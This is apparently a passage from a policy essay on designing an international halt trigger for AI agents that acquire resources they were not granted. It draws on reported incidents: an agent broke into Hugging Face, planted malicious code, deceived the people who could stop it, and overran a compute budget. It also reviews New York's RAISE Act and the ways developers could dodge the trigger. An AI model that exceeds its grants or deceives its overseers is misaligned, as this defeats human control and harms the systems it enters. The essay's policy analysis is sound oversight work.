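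AISI's incident suggests the opposite. The worst actions were the attempts to plant malicious code and to deceive the people who might stop it, and neither is an acquisition. Only the fake accounts, the least serious part of the incident, would have met the trigger. An agent with a broad enough grant could do the same damage without meeting the trigger, and so could an obedient agent whose operator wanted the damage done.

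An operator also can't grant rights it doesn't have. If OpenAI had signed a grant allowing its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, the break-in would have been no less harmful. The agreement should therefore recognise a grant only for things that the operator owns, can lawfully buy, or has the owner's permission to use. Many harmful acts would then again fall under the trigger, although harmful uses of things the operator bought legally would not.

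#### New York's change of definition

New York's lawmakers started with a similar test and later dropped it. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, listed as a safety incident any action a frontier model took on its own without a user's request. Such behaviour counted only if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains.

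That wording is gone. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original text and defined four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
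- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers have until then to register with the state.

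The new definition would miss most cases in which an agent acquires something it was not granted. Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so only the deception clause could plausibly cover it. That clause excludes tests designed to elicit the deception, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test is one. The March rental would clearly fall outside the definition. New York wanted reports of serious danger, and the narrower definition may be reasonable for that purpose, but a state that hoped to use such reports as evidence for a halt would receive very few.

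The Act's rule for when the reporting period starts would be worth borrowing. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The 72 hours can therefore start before the company has concluded that there was an incident. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's deadline might have run from 5 July, when its responders found an unauthorized user with administrator access, rather than from 20 July.

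### Getting around the trigger

The simplest way for a developer to avoid a halt is to authorize everything the agent might do. If the developer's March grant had allowed 10,000 accelerators with no budget, the agent could have used 7.44 million accelerator-hours without a breach. It used 11,000, which is 0.15% of that amount but 76% of the 14,400 budgeted in the real grant. Auditors could make this comparison over several months and ask the developer to justify any grant far larger than the agent's past needs. Some spare room is legitimate because a research team can't always predict its workload, so a wide gap should lead to questions, not automatically to a penalty.

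A developer could also try to avoid a halt by approving the acquisition afterwards. Registering grants in advance prevents backdating, but an employee could still openly approve the third rental on 9 March, with the correct date. If that undid the breach, developers would approve every breach that came to light. If an approval instead takes effect only from its registration, the developer can keep useful machines and the earlier breach still stands. Inspectors should also count these approvals, because a developer that approves nine out of ten oversteps is in effect running its agent under a broader grant than the one it registered.

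The case is harder when the host government orders the acquisition. An intelligence agency might tell the developer to have its agent gather computing power or enter a foreign network, and to keep the order secret. The developer then has a grant that it can't register, and the verifying state sees an acquisition with neither a grant nor a notice. New York's Act excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A halt agreement with the same exception would let each state excuse its own agents by declaring their work official. Without the exception, the host state would have to either reveal a secret operation or accept a halt at one of its own companies. Governments have rarely accepted limits on their intelligence services, so negotiators may have to settle for a cap on secret acquisitions, though such a cap would be very hard to verify.

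Operators can also lie about whether they gave the order. Because the trigger is not met if the operator granted the acquisition, a developer whose agent acted alone would be tempted to claim to have ordered the purchase, at least if it was legal. A developer that ordered its agent to break into a competitor would be tempted to deny it, and might accept a halt to avoid prosecution. Counting only registered grants defeats the false claim. It also makes the false denial useless for avoiding a halt, because an unregistered order is treated the same as no order.

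What happens next still depends on whether someone ordered the break-in. If the agent acted alone, inspectors need to find out why before training resumes. If someone gave the order, the problem is the company or its government, and a pause in training won't fix it. A registered hash of the agent's instructions would help inspectors tell the two cases apart, though an operator could have given the real order through another channel.

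### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement came out of a three-day summit in Washington between Presidents Trump and Xi. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, and China's published statement gave few details. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized".

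An incident channel lets one government tell another that something has happened, but it falls far short of a halt trigger because it gives the second government no way to check the report and obliges nobody to stop. If the OpenAI incident had reached China through such a channel, Chinese officials would have had to trust the American account, including the dates on which OpenAI's staff noticed each warning sign.

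Support for slowing down when necessary has grown inside the industry. In August, a month after leading figures at the major developers appealed for pacing tools, OpenAI wrote that keeping safeguards ahead of the risks could include "pacing capabilities when needed". In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, 2026).

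A host state would need a power of that kind to carry out a halt it had agreed to. But the bill's duty to report incidents applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Both July incidents happened during tests, and so did the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June and 5 July. A halt agreement that copied this exemption would miss the events that have come closest to meeting its trigger.

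Distrust affects even reporting. A government that expects reporting to set back its own developer's training by weeks will hesitate to do it, and will suspect that its rival is hesitating too. The two countries could reduce this problem by agreeing that a prompt report through the channel counts as notice and never by itself leads to a halt. The reporting state could attach hashes of the relevant logs, alerts and grants without disclosing their contents. That would commit it to one version of events within days, and the two countries could decide later who may read the records.
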